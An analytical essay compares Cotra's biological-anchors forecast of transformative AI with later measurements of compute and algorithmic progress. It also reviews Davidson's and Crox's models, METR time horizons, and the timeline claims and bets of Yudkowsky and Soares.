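Most of Cotra's inputs are yearly rates, and about six years of data on them now exist, but nobody can yet compare Carlsmith's credences with the events they describe. In February 2026, Alexander checked Cotra's forecast for effective compute in Astral Codex Ten. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but by Alexander's figures it grew about 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold.

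He seems to be right about the inputs, but his diagnosis only partly explains the 2050 date, because Cotra's model also contains limits that keep the date later even when the trends run faster.

### The inputs one by one

Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI. John Crox used them in 2025 to update a later extension of Cotra's model, and Alexander took his numbers from Crox. Cotra's yearly multiples in the table are calculated from the doubling and halving times in her report.

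| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later measurements and estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | about $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 4x until 2025, then about 1.4x | about 2.5x |
| Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.3x | 1.3x to 1.6x |
| Yearly growth in training computation | about 5x until 2025, then 1.9x | 3.6x to 5x |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.2x to 1.4x | about 3x |
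| Yearly growth in effective compute | about 7x until 2025, then 2.5x | 10.7x to 12x |

The $400 million is an Epoch estimate that Crox cited for GPT-4.5, a large model OpenAI released in early 2025. Cotra's $1 billion forecast was 2.5 times that estimate. The superforecasters' $35 million forecast for 2024 was about one-eleventh of it, although they made their forecast two years after hers. According to Hadshar, when Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, she was already more doubtful that there would be a $1 billion training run by 2025.

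Cotra's assumption about later years looks worse. She expected spending growth to slow sharply after 2025, and so far it hasn't. Epoch AI's *Publications* page puts Anthropic's spending on computation at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals include experiments and the cost of serving customers, so they are weak evidence of what any single training run costs. Crox noted that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, which would make GPT-4.5's training run only about 6% of a year's budget. Cotra had expected the final run to take up a much larger share of a developer's spending.

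The price of computation fell at almost exactly the rate she assumed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an Epoch estimate of about 1.3-fold more FLOP per dollar each year, and Crox used a range of 1.35 to 1.6. But her starting point was too expensive. In 2022 she made three corrections, which Hadshar lists. Nvidia's newer A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. With the middle of each range, the combined correction is

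2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4

This raised her figure for 2025 from about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar to 3.8 × 10^18. The new figure was still too low, since Epoch's estimate had passed it by 2023.

Alexander added the length of training runs, which he said Cotra had ignored. Using the same chips for six months instead of three doubles the computation. Whether Cotra left this out depends on how one counts spending. Alexander counted spending on chips and data centres, which a company buys once and can use for runs of any length. Cotra started from the hourly rent of a chip, so a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much and already appears in her model as higher spending. Adding run length to her model as a separate trend therefore risks counting it twice.

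Together these inputs determine the computation that goes into the largest models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts its growth at about fivefold a year, enough for a 3,000-fold increase by 2030 if it continues. Crox used four- to fivefold, and Alexander 3.6-fold. So Cotra's forecast for physical computation was good until 2025. Alexander's figure makes this hard to see because it describes the growth Cotra expected in *effective* compute, and is roughly her model's average over the fifteen years from 2020, with fast growth at the start and slow growth afterwards.

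### Where the algorithmic estimate went wrong

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra lowered this to between 1.2 and 1.4 to allow for the difficulty of a general task. On a log scale, that adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between the midpoint of her range, 1.3, and the later estimate of 3. The rest is the difference between Hernandez and Brown's 1.7 and the later estimate.

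Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's performance was an easy target. Later research showed that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Researchers have already made the obvious efficiency gains on easy tasks, while frontier systems still have a lot of room for improvement. If so, Cotra's adjustment went in the wrong direction. Her reason was sensible, but she didn't know about a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

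Epoch AI described three techniques that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to make its models cheaper to train and run. One of them, a mixture of experts, divides a network into parts and uses only a few of them for each word. Epoch considered the three techniques typical of the improvements in methods and data that cut the cost of developing a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year.

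### From growth rates to a date

If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the time needed to increase it by a factor *R* is

years = log *R* / log *g*

Alexander described the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that distance in about 22 years, by 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover it in about 12, by 2032.

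The same division works for each of Cotra's anchors. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The requirements below are her median estimates for 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Year at 3.6x a year | Year at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2040 | 2031 |
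| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, even the computation of every nervous system in evolution could be repeated by 2037, which is a reason to distrust the later rows. If the cost of the largest run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches 1% of American GDP in about 2031. After that, spending can hardly keep growing at the same pace. Alexander guessed that a collapse in AI investment would delay progress by only a year or two, since Google and a few very rich people would keep investing. A reader replied on Astral Codex Ten that investors would also stop building chip factories, so the amount of new computation would stay roughly constant from year to year.

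Effective compute passed the median of the lifetime anchor (first row) in about 2024, and transformative AI did not follow. Cotra had given that anchor only 5% of the weight.

### The limits in Cotra's model

At the growth rate Alexander says Cotra expected, simple division gives 2042, eight years before her median of 2050. Her model gives a later date mainly because it assumes that spending growth slows after 2025 and stops once spending reaches 1% of GDP, and because it caps how much better algorithms can reduce each anchor's compute requirement. For the medium-horizon anchor, the cap is a thousandfold reduction.

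These limits matter more than the rates. In the simplified version of the model, the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable in 2044. The table shows how that date changes when the measured rates replace her assumptions.

| Change to the calculation | Year affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year, up to the same thousandfold limit | 2044 |
| Spending grows 2.5x a year after 2025, up to the same 1% of GDP | 2044 |
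| Both changes, with both limits | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year without a limit | 2033 |
| The same, and spending grows 2.5x a year | 2031 |

With the limits in place, faster progress only means that the developer reaches them sooner, then waits until 2044 for chips to get cheap enough. The full model spreads each anchor over many orders of magnitude, so faster rates would still bring forward the cheaper part of each range. But for this anchor, Alexander's claim that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast "very close" holds only if the limit is also removed.

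Algorithms that improve threefold a year from 2020 reach a thousandfold improvement in 2026. If that pace continues for another two or three years, Cotra's limit was too low, at least for the kinds of task that researchers measure. If progress slows sharply now, the limit may have been about right and her date could become plausible again.

### Davidson's extension and Crox's re-run

Crox worked with a model published in 2023 by Davidson, who had earlier written the report on semi-informative priors. Davidson's model includes a factor that Cotra's left out, that AI systems can help build better AI systems. In it, effective compute determines what share of human tasks AI can do, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Systems that can do some research tasks speed up work on chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute and allows the next systems to do more. Investors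 also spend more once they notice what AI could earn.

Davidson's central estimate was that going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about four orders of magnitude more effective compute. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gave about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years and an 80% chance that it takes less than ten. When he counted only AI research tasks, the chances fell to 30% and 70%. AI would probably automate research before the rest of the economy, so research would already be speeding up by the time AI could do 20% of tasks across the economy. In a 2023 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that Davidson also expected significantly superhuman systems within about a year of full automation.

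According to Alexander, adding this self-improvement feedback moved the median by only about ten years, from 2053 to 2043, though Crox gives the original model's date as about 2040. Many forecasters now consider even Davidson's 2043 date late.

Crox changed two things. Davidson's original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Crox replaced this with growth of about 12-fold based on Epoch's data. This moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get algorithms improving threefold a year, he had to assume that the resources going into software research grow 2.4-fold a year. In Davidson's model each doubling of those resources produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency:

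2.4^1.25 ≈ 3

Research budgets can't grow like that indefinitely, which is one reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow unless AI systems take over much of the research.

Crox's second change was to lower the requirement, which Davidson had set at 10^36 FLOP with 2022 methods, using an approach much like Cotra's. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 had about 10^27 effective FLOP and guessed that they could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then followed Davidson's curve from 2.5% to 100% and got a requirement of 2 × 10^32, almost four orders of magnitude lower than Davidson's. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. Crox then built three scenarios. Growth slows over time in the central and conservative scenarios and continues at its current rate in the aggressive one. Their dates ranged from 2026 to 2035 and averaged 2030.

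Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but his account leaves out the second change. The measured growth rates alone give 2034, and Crox thought they accounted for about half of the total shift. The other half depends on a guess about what AI could do in 2024. Crox found some support for the guess in tests and interviews with researchers, and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. His re-run only partly tests Cotra's structure with corrected inputs, because it also drops the biological estimate that gave the report its name.

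His most aggressive scenario had AI doing all tasks by the end of 2026. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Alexander's threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing the same study, gives a range of two- to sixfold.

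Later estimates vary much more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch, groups models by estimated capability and measures how fast the least training computation used so far in each group falls. It estimates a fall of about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. A researcher at MIRI put "catch-up" progress, the speed at which later developers match an ability that someone else has already reached, at between 16- and 60-fold a year.

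The table shows how long twelve orders of magnitude would take at each rate if physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 1.3x | 18 |
| 3x | 12 |
| 6x | 9 |
| 16x | 7 |
| 60x | 5 |

Counting from 2020, the last row gives 2025. If algorithms had improved 60-fold every year at the frontier, AI would already have covered the whole distance. Either the distance is longer than Alexander thought or, as seems more likely, catch-up progress is the wrong measure here. Developers who are catching up know which methods worked and can train on text that stronger models wrote, but there is no transformative AI yet to copy. Cotra gave a similar reason for lowering her own estimate.

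Algorithmic progress may also not be independent of spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations: the switch from an older kind of language network to the transformer, and a better way of dividing computation between model size and the amount of data. Both save more computation as models get larger. A steady yearly rate of progress may therefore mostly reflect the steady growth of training runs, and if spending levels off, algorithmic progress may slow too. Cotra's model and Alexander's multiplication of 3.6 by 3 both treat the two as separate trends.

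### Nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn on sensitivity

The blogger nostalgebraist was one of two earlier critics who had asked which inputs the result depends on. He argued that Cotra's model added little to the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would continue. He reasoned that if chips improve forever, someone can eventually afford any amount of computation, however strange the reason for wanting it. He added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single study of image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

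Alexander answered that Moore's law is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is useful once people accept that assumption. He also thought AGI was on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. He agreed with nostalgebraist that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers, but thought nostalgebraist had mentioned the important one only as an aside.

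The criticism is stronger than this suggests, because nostalgebraist described Cotra's model accurately. In the simplified model, the medium-horizon date stays at 2044 when spending grows and algorithms improve faster, but it moves to 2057 if the price of computation halves every 4.1 years, as the superforecasters expected, instead of every 2.5. Events have still favoured Alexander, because developers raised spending and improved algorithms much faster than Cotra assumed, which may make the limits in her model irrelevant.

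Hobbhahn, who objected to Cotra's fixed rates, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected, though he had two more years of data. An example shows the effect of using a distribution of rates instead. Suppose that AI requires twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute, and that yearly growth is equally likely to be 2-, 3.6- or 10.7-fold. AI would then arrive in 40, 22 or 12 years, which gives a one in three chance that it arrives before 2035, whereas a forecast using only the middle rate would give no chance.

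Cotra's wide range of requirements kept her from being that certain, but Hadshar reports that Cotra's best-guess inputs gave only about an 8% chance by 2030. Alexander accepted Hobbhahn's point and thought that if Cotra had used distributions, she could have run a formal sensitivity analysis, which would have shown that algorithmic progress was a crucial input before anyone knew its true value.

Some later forecasters have worked this way. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) draws every parameter from a range. It assumes that algorithms are improving fivefold a year in January 2026, and that the supply of computation grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The method is more careful than Cotra's, but METR calls these values "basically educated guesses", so they may be no better than hers.

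### Cotra's revised dates

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She attributed most of the change to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" and less to events.

A commenter on Alexander's retrospective at Astral Codex Ten found this suspicious, and suggested that Cotra might have settled on a respectable date in advance because of social pressure. If she had started with the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed some other input to keep the date. She and Carlsmith both later revised their estimates in the direction that opinion around them was moving. The commenter wasn't accusing either of deliberate deception.

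Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less. Hernandez and Brown's study was the only one of its kind that Cotra could have used, and nearly everything else in the model turned out about right. Even if she had rounded the study's result up, her date would have been far too late. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 update made about five changes that shortened the timeline, and that none was a straightforward increase in algorithmic progress. So she had other ways to reach an earlier date.

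The commenter is right on this narrower point. The limits on algorithmic progress were also based on judgment rather than a study, and they do a lot to keep the forecast date near the middle of the century. She could therefore have adjusted the result, but this doesn't show that she did.

By 2026 her timelines were much shorter. In Planned Obsolescence, she described three stages in the automation of AI research. AI reaches *adequacy* when it can make some progress without humans, *parity* when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the humans, and *supremacy* when removing the humans would speed research up. She expected adequacy within the next couple of years and would not have been totally shocked if it had already happened. She thought parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more, which would put supremacy around 2031.

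These stages are not the same as transformative AI, and Cotra warned that when a milestone seems only a few years away, a small change in its definition can double or triple the forecast. But she thought parity in AI research would massively accelerate progress. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, debated a more demanding milestone, AI that could keep increasing its own numbers if every human died. Cotra thought it was nearly imminent, while Lee thought it might never happen.

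### Task length and horizon length

Alexander also used METR's time horizons to judge Cotra's anchors. When he wrote, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were working through tasks that take several hours, and were about to reach tasks that take a day. He concluded that the short-horizon anchor was "ruled out". He also thought the long-horizon anchor was unlikely, because people can split most projects into parts that take less than a year.

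This treats two quantities as one. METR measures the length of task an AI can complete, while Cotra's horizon length depends on how soon a model gets useful feedback in training. For example, a language model that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback after every word, so its horizon length is under a second. The same model may later write a program that would take a person six hours to write. If anything, this success supports assuming short horizons, since it shows that training with quick feedback can produce a model that does long tasks.

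The comparison is less clear for recent systems. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, and on long tasks the reward may come only after hours of work. That is closer to Cotra's medium horizon. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts that the pace will fall again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending and can no longer grow faster than the rest.

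Cotra's numbers don't rule out the short-horizon anchor either. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, it was about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2026, a twentieth of the anchor's median. At that rate it would reach the median in about 2027, and the anchor could then be tested.

The choice of horizon matters more than Alexander thought. He considered it minor against a total distance of twelve orders of magnitude, but the medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart. Closing that gap would take nearly 13 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year, and about seven if it is 10.7-fold. Fast growth has made this choice, Cotra's largest uncertainty, less important, but it has not settled which horizon is right.

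Time horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a person years or decades, provided the tasks need few new ideas and the results are easy to check. The same post gave just under a 30% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, up from 15% but still far lower than a time horizon of decades would suggest.

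### Forecasts in 2026

Transformative AI has not arrived, so Cotra's date has not yet been tested. Alexander wrote that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible and that the current debate ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Most forecasts by people who follow AI research closely are at the early end of this range. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

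In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| METR's simple model | 99% of AI research automated | about 2032 |
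| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters | Better than top professionals, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Institute's experts | Better than top professionals, if before 2100 | 2050 |

The last two dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. A 50% chance of arrival by 2050 under that assumption is only about 40% overall, so without it the experts' median would be later than 2050. Part of the gap between the experts and Kokotajlo comes from the definition, since a company could replace its programmers long before AI outperforms the best lawyers and managers, and part comes from disagreement about speed. The institute's earlier panels underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to give the experts' dates less weight, though those errors were on short-term benchmarks.

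80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers the year's jump in AI revenue, a breakthrough in mathematics, and AI's continuing struggle to run a business. It also gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible. Cotra's model put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at about one in twelve. If it takes until the middle of the century, her median will look accurate, even though the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed was wrong.

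## The objectors' own forecasts

Yudkowsky and Soares put few dates in writing before 2022, and those are hard to score. The most specific is 1 January 2030, the deadline in a bet between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan.

### A bet on the end of the world

Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, he paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" has ended the world by the deadline. The world does not count as ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Caplan explained in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the optimist has to pay first so that the pessimist can spend the money before the predicted end of the world.

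In his 2022 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander read this as 50-50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". The odds are even only if one ignores the thirteen years between the two payments. If Yudkowsky can earn a return of *r* a year above inflation, he breaks even when the probability *p* that AI ends the world satisfies

100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × (1 − p)

With no return, *p* is 50%. At 2% a year it is 35%, and at 5% it is about 6%. Above 5.5%, Yudkowsky profits even if he is certain the world will survive. Caplan saw this and called the wager primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

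Yudkowsky's own explanation was that Caplan kept winning bets, so he proposed one that Caplan could win only if the world survived. Yudkowsky himself had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Trump winning the presidency. He wrote that the new bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", though he felt intuitively that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for. The bet therefore shows that he took an early catastrophe seriously in 2017, but not how likely he thought it was.

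A commenter under Caplan's post described an older bet with Yudkowsky. The commenter had paid him $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody built a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to gain from the bet if he thinks that outcome is less than 1% likely. The bet is mostly about how dangerous such a machine would be, and it has no deadline.

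### No median year

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never tried to produce a median year for AGI. He considered naming years harmful to clear thinking and feared that any written probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. He also thought that dwelling on dates was bad for people's mental health. But he admitted that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". He added that if an AI trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, ends the world, it will probably do so before "say 2040(???)".

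Yudkowsky also wrote that anyone whose model was good enough to produce a year such as 2050 should be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future. One of the predictions in his own essay concerned mixture of experts, a technique that later helped make DeepSeek's models cheaper. He did not expect it to go anywhere, though he had hedged somewhat by saying that he wouldn't draw attention to a technique he thought promising.

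One of Yudkowsky's two predictions was wrong, and nobody has tested the other, his guess that a brain-sized GPT-3 would do little better than a future GPT-4. He put that size at 300 trillion parameters, and no developer is publicly known to have trained a model near it. He also did not define the level he expected GPT-4 to reach.

Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts erred in both directions. In 1999 he expected superhuman AI too soon, and in 2016 he bet against AlphaGo. He says in the essay that, judging by how he felt when AlphaGo and GPT-3 appeared, he had half forgotten that the levels of AI performance he had argued for were minimums. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argued that he had made a dramatic, seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career, and concluded that his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers.

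### Soares's 85% by 2070

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares put an 85% chance on sufficiently advanced AI becoming feasible by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 65%.

Soares had six reasons. He thought AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go. In about 2006, people said that AGI was far off because machines couldn't recognise images, play Go or write simple programs. Machines had since done all of these, and sceptics could no longer name a clear obstacle. He thought the world looked much as it had shortly before other inventions, though he admitted that it might also look that way when an invention was somewhat further away. He would not have been shocked to learn, in two years or in twenty, that some group was on the brink of AGI. He had also adjusted his expectations until progress was faster than he expected about as often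 as it was slower, which left him expecting a lot of progress.

Soares's remaining reason was that compute-based estimates such as Cotra's were "pretty conservative". He didn't think human-level intelligence required as much computation as a human brain uses, and he thought new ideas could matter a great deal over fifty years. Carlsmith replied that Cotra had already adjusted for better algorithms. Her adjustment was too small, so Soares was right that her estimate erred on the conservative side.

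Carlsmith's other replies were stronger. He pointed out that neuroscience had also made good progress for fifty years, yet people might still be less than halfway to copying a human brain in software. He also thought people might be unable to name the obstacles to AGI because they didn't understand what it required, whereas engineers can list the problems with a very fast interstellar spacecraft because they know the basic physics.

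Soares conceded that he had exaggerated slightly. He was willing to say that certain kinds of theorem-proving would come "just before the end", and he thought really good programming and theorem-proving were very close to full AGI. This is the most testable part of his forecast. In 2026, 80,000 Hours reported a breakthrough in mathematics, but also that AI still struggled to run a business. Either AGI is now close, or mathematics and general competence are easier to separate than Soares thought. He didn't specify which kinds of theorem-proving he meant, so nobody can settle this from his comments.

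Soares's 85% commits him to very little before 2070. A constant yearly chance of AGI would put the median date at about 2039, but the figure is also compatible with a median in the 2050s. Soares summed up his attitude to the subject as "wanna bet?" Carlsmith was open to betting against a demanding version of the claim, but wanted to work out his own dates first.

### Either current methods or better ones

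Yudkowsky's case for dates before 2050 is a disjunctive argument. Either the methods of 2021 lead to AGI fairly soon, or they don't and researchers find something better in the following decades. In probabilities,

P(AGI by 2050) = P(current methods succeed) + P(they don't) × P(a better method does | they don't)

where every success has to come by 2050. Suppose that someone accepts Cotra's model as a forecast for current methods, which gives them about an even chance. If better methods would succeed 20% of the time when current ones fail, the total is

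0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

Any positive chance that better methods will produce AGI raises the total probability, which moves the median date earlier. But the result is earlier than Cotra's date only for someone who starts with her 50%, and Yudkowsky rejected her calculation completely. A sceptic who gives current methods a 10% chance and better methods 20% gets a total of 28%, and so expects AGI later than Cotra did.

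Forecasting a date requires knowing how quickly researchers discover new methods. Yudkowsky said he knew far less about when the next change would come than about whether better methods exist.

The argument would have worked equally well in 1988 to show that Moravec's date was too late, since either the methods of that time would produce AGI soon or researchers would find better ones before 2010. The fictional Open Philanthropy in Yudkowsky's dialogue raises this objection, and he answers that he doesn't give it "zero weight". He thinks that in 1988 Moravec's figure was almost irrelevant and the correct answer was "I don't know". Someone who applied this view consistently would have given the same answer in 2021.

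### Whether the methods changed

In his 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander took Yudkowsky to have predicted a change too large to express as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. No such change had come, and models had mostly kept improving with computation as researchers expected. Alexander saw one interesting break in the trends since Cotra's report, the arrival in 2024 of *test-time compute*, which lets a model do more computation while it works on an answer. Developers train the models that do this, called "reasoning models", partly by reinforcement learning. Alexander did not think this break was big enough to count as the change Yudkowsky had predicted.

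A critic replied on LessWrong that it was "exactly the kind of thing" Yudkowsky had been talking about. The critic estimated that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier numbered GPT model had used about a hundred times as much as the one before it. The critic admitted that reasoning models felt like a smaller change than the arrival of the transformer, but thought they had changed how performance grows with computation, the relationship Cotra relied on.

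If GPT-5 was as large an improvement as earlier steps, reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in computation. That is one of the roughly twelve orders of magnitude that Alexander put between GPT-3 and AGI, which supports his view that the change was small. But if algorithms halve the computation needed every two years, as Cotra assumed for her medium-horizon anchor, a tenfold saving takes more than six years. The tenfold estimate for reasoning is very rough, because a company's version numbers don't measure ability.

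Another commenter thought the gain might not continue. They argued that running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, and that reinforcement learning had improved quickly partly because developers had used so little of it before.

Yudkowsky's essay set a less demanding test than Alexander's. Yudkowsky wrote that even a fairly small change within deep learning, such as a mixture of experts that really worked, would make Cotra's calculation useless if it cut the computation required by more than half in two years. At the threefold yearly improvement that Alexander cites, the requirement falls ninefold in two years, so the prediction came true by this standard, and reasoning models probably contributed. But Cotra's model can represent faster improvement, and a user only has to change one input and the limit on it. The larger claim, that the route to AGI would make her whole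 way of counting computation irrelevant, has not come true so far. Reasoning models are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and they still improve when developers spend more computation on them.

This isn't a failed forecast either, because Yudkowsky gave no deadline and wrote that if the world ended as early as 2025, the technology might still be very similar to that of 2021.

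### Credit for the direction

Alexander still judged that Yudkowsky's disjunctive reasoning was "basically on the mark", because deep learning had succeeded quickly. That judgment is premature because transformative AI hasn't arrived, although most forecasters who follow the field closely now expect it well before 2050. If they are right, Yudkowsky was right to expect it sooner than 2050, but partly for the wrong reason, since he suspected that the GPT design would level off and was relying more on the discovery of something better.

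He deserves more credit for distrusting the model's adjustable numbers. He made a sarcastic remark about one of them, the halving time for algorithms, which Alexander later blamed for most of the error.

Correctly predicting whether a forecast date is too early or too late is weak evidence of skill. Suppose one forecaster was certain that Cotra's date was too late, and another thought it equally likely to be too late or too early. If the date proves too late, the first forecaster will have given that outcome only twice the probability that the second did.

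The critic on LessWrong concluded, much more strongly, that Cotra's forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's was much better. The critic argued that a chain of rough guesses works only when each guess is fairly close. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically combine into an error of less than a factor of five, but one input that nobody can guess ruins the result. The critic also thought that counting the computation done by nematodes should have made readers suspicious of the other anchors. That worry about Cotra's choice of anchors is reasonable, and nobody yet knows how much computation is actually required. But only Cotra's forecast had a date, which makes the comparison with Yudkowsky's lopsided.

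Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a comment on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, a post by a Redwood Research researcher. He said that people had believed Cotra's 2050 forecast and Carlsmith's 5% estimate because the numbers sounded moderate, and that others had recognised them as absurd at the time. He also wrote that Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Other commenters pointed out that the 80% was the probability of strong incentives to build a narrower class of systems, and he accepted the correction.

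In the same discussion, one commenter objected to the claim that the errors had been obvious, writing that people should give credit for a correct prediction made in advance, but that calling it obvious afterwards adds no evidence. Another answered that an error of reasoning can be worth studying even if it becomes clear only in hindsight, like a flaw in a proof that mathematicians find after someone discovers a counterexample. Both points are sound. But a desire to sound moderate could at most explain why Cotra made a mistake, and critics have to find the mistake in her report first.

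### What a funder could have done in 2021

Suppose a funder in 2021 is considering a programme to train researchers that will take fifteen years to show results. Cotra's estimates give an 85% chance that transformative AI will not arrive before 2036. Soares gave no yearly figures, but the table spreads his 85% evenly over the years to 2070.

| AI arrives by | Cotra | Soares, if the yearly chance is constant |
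|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 10% | 32% |
| 2036 | 15% | 44% |
| 2052 | 50% | 70% |

Under the second set of figures, the programme has only a 56% chance of finishing in time, so projects that produce results within five years look much better by comparison. The two forecasters were not predicting the date of exactly the same event, but a funder could still have used both sets of figures to decide how to divide a budget.

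Yudkowsky instead wrote that people without special knowledge should have a general policy that doesn't need more than two years of warning. This rule would have helped a funder with some decisions, such as starting urgent work before the signs were clear and supporting people who could act at short notice. The rule allows a fifteen-year programme but gives no way to decide how much to spend on one.

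Cotra's figures also supported some urgency, since a 10% chance of transformative AI within about a decade is large for such a consequential event. A funder who planned only for 2050 would have been misusing her report. The critic on LessWrong thought the report had probably made funders' decisions worse, but gave no example of a grant the report had changed.

A commenter there described a third approach. In 2015 an employer asked the commenter to estimate the size of a market ten years ahead, but reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold. The commenter explained this in the introduction and supplied a flowchart of possible developments and responses instead of a number. A funder could have planned for AI in the same way, but it would still have had to decide how much to spend on each possibility before knowing which one would happen.

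### The AI Futures model

Some people close to the rationalists have since built their own quantitative models. The best known, by the AI Futures Project, accompanied *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who both reviewed Carlsmith's report, work on the project, and Alexander wrote the scenario's story.

One version of the model starts with the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, which it put at 15 minutes in 2025. It then projects when that length will reach the level of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply. Lifland set that level at ten-year tasks, and a colleague set it at six-week tasks. The task length doubles every 4.5 months at first. In about 40% of the simulations it keeps doubling at that rate, and in about another 40% each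 doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The model also accounts for AI speeding up research, which makes the projected date earlier.

The model doesn't use an estimate of the brain's computation, so it avoids the part of Cotra's method that Yudkowsky criticized most. But it still extends a trend to a threshold that the forecasters had to guess. Lifland's threshold is about eighty times his colleague's, but if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, the trend covers that gap in only about two years and four months.

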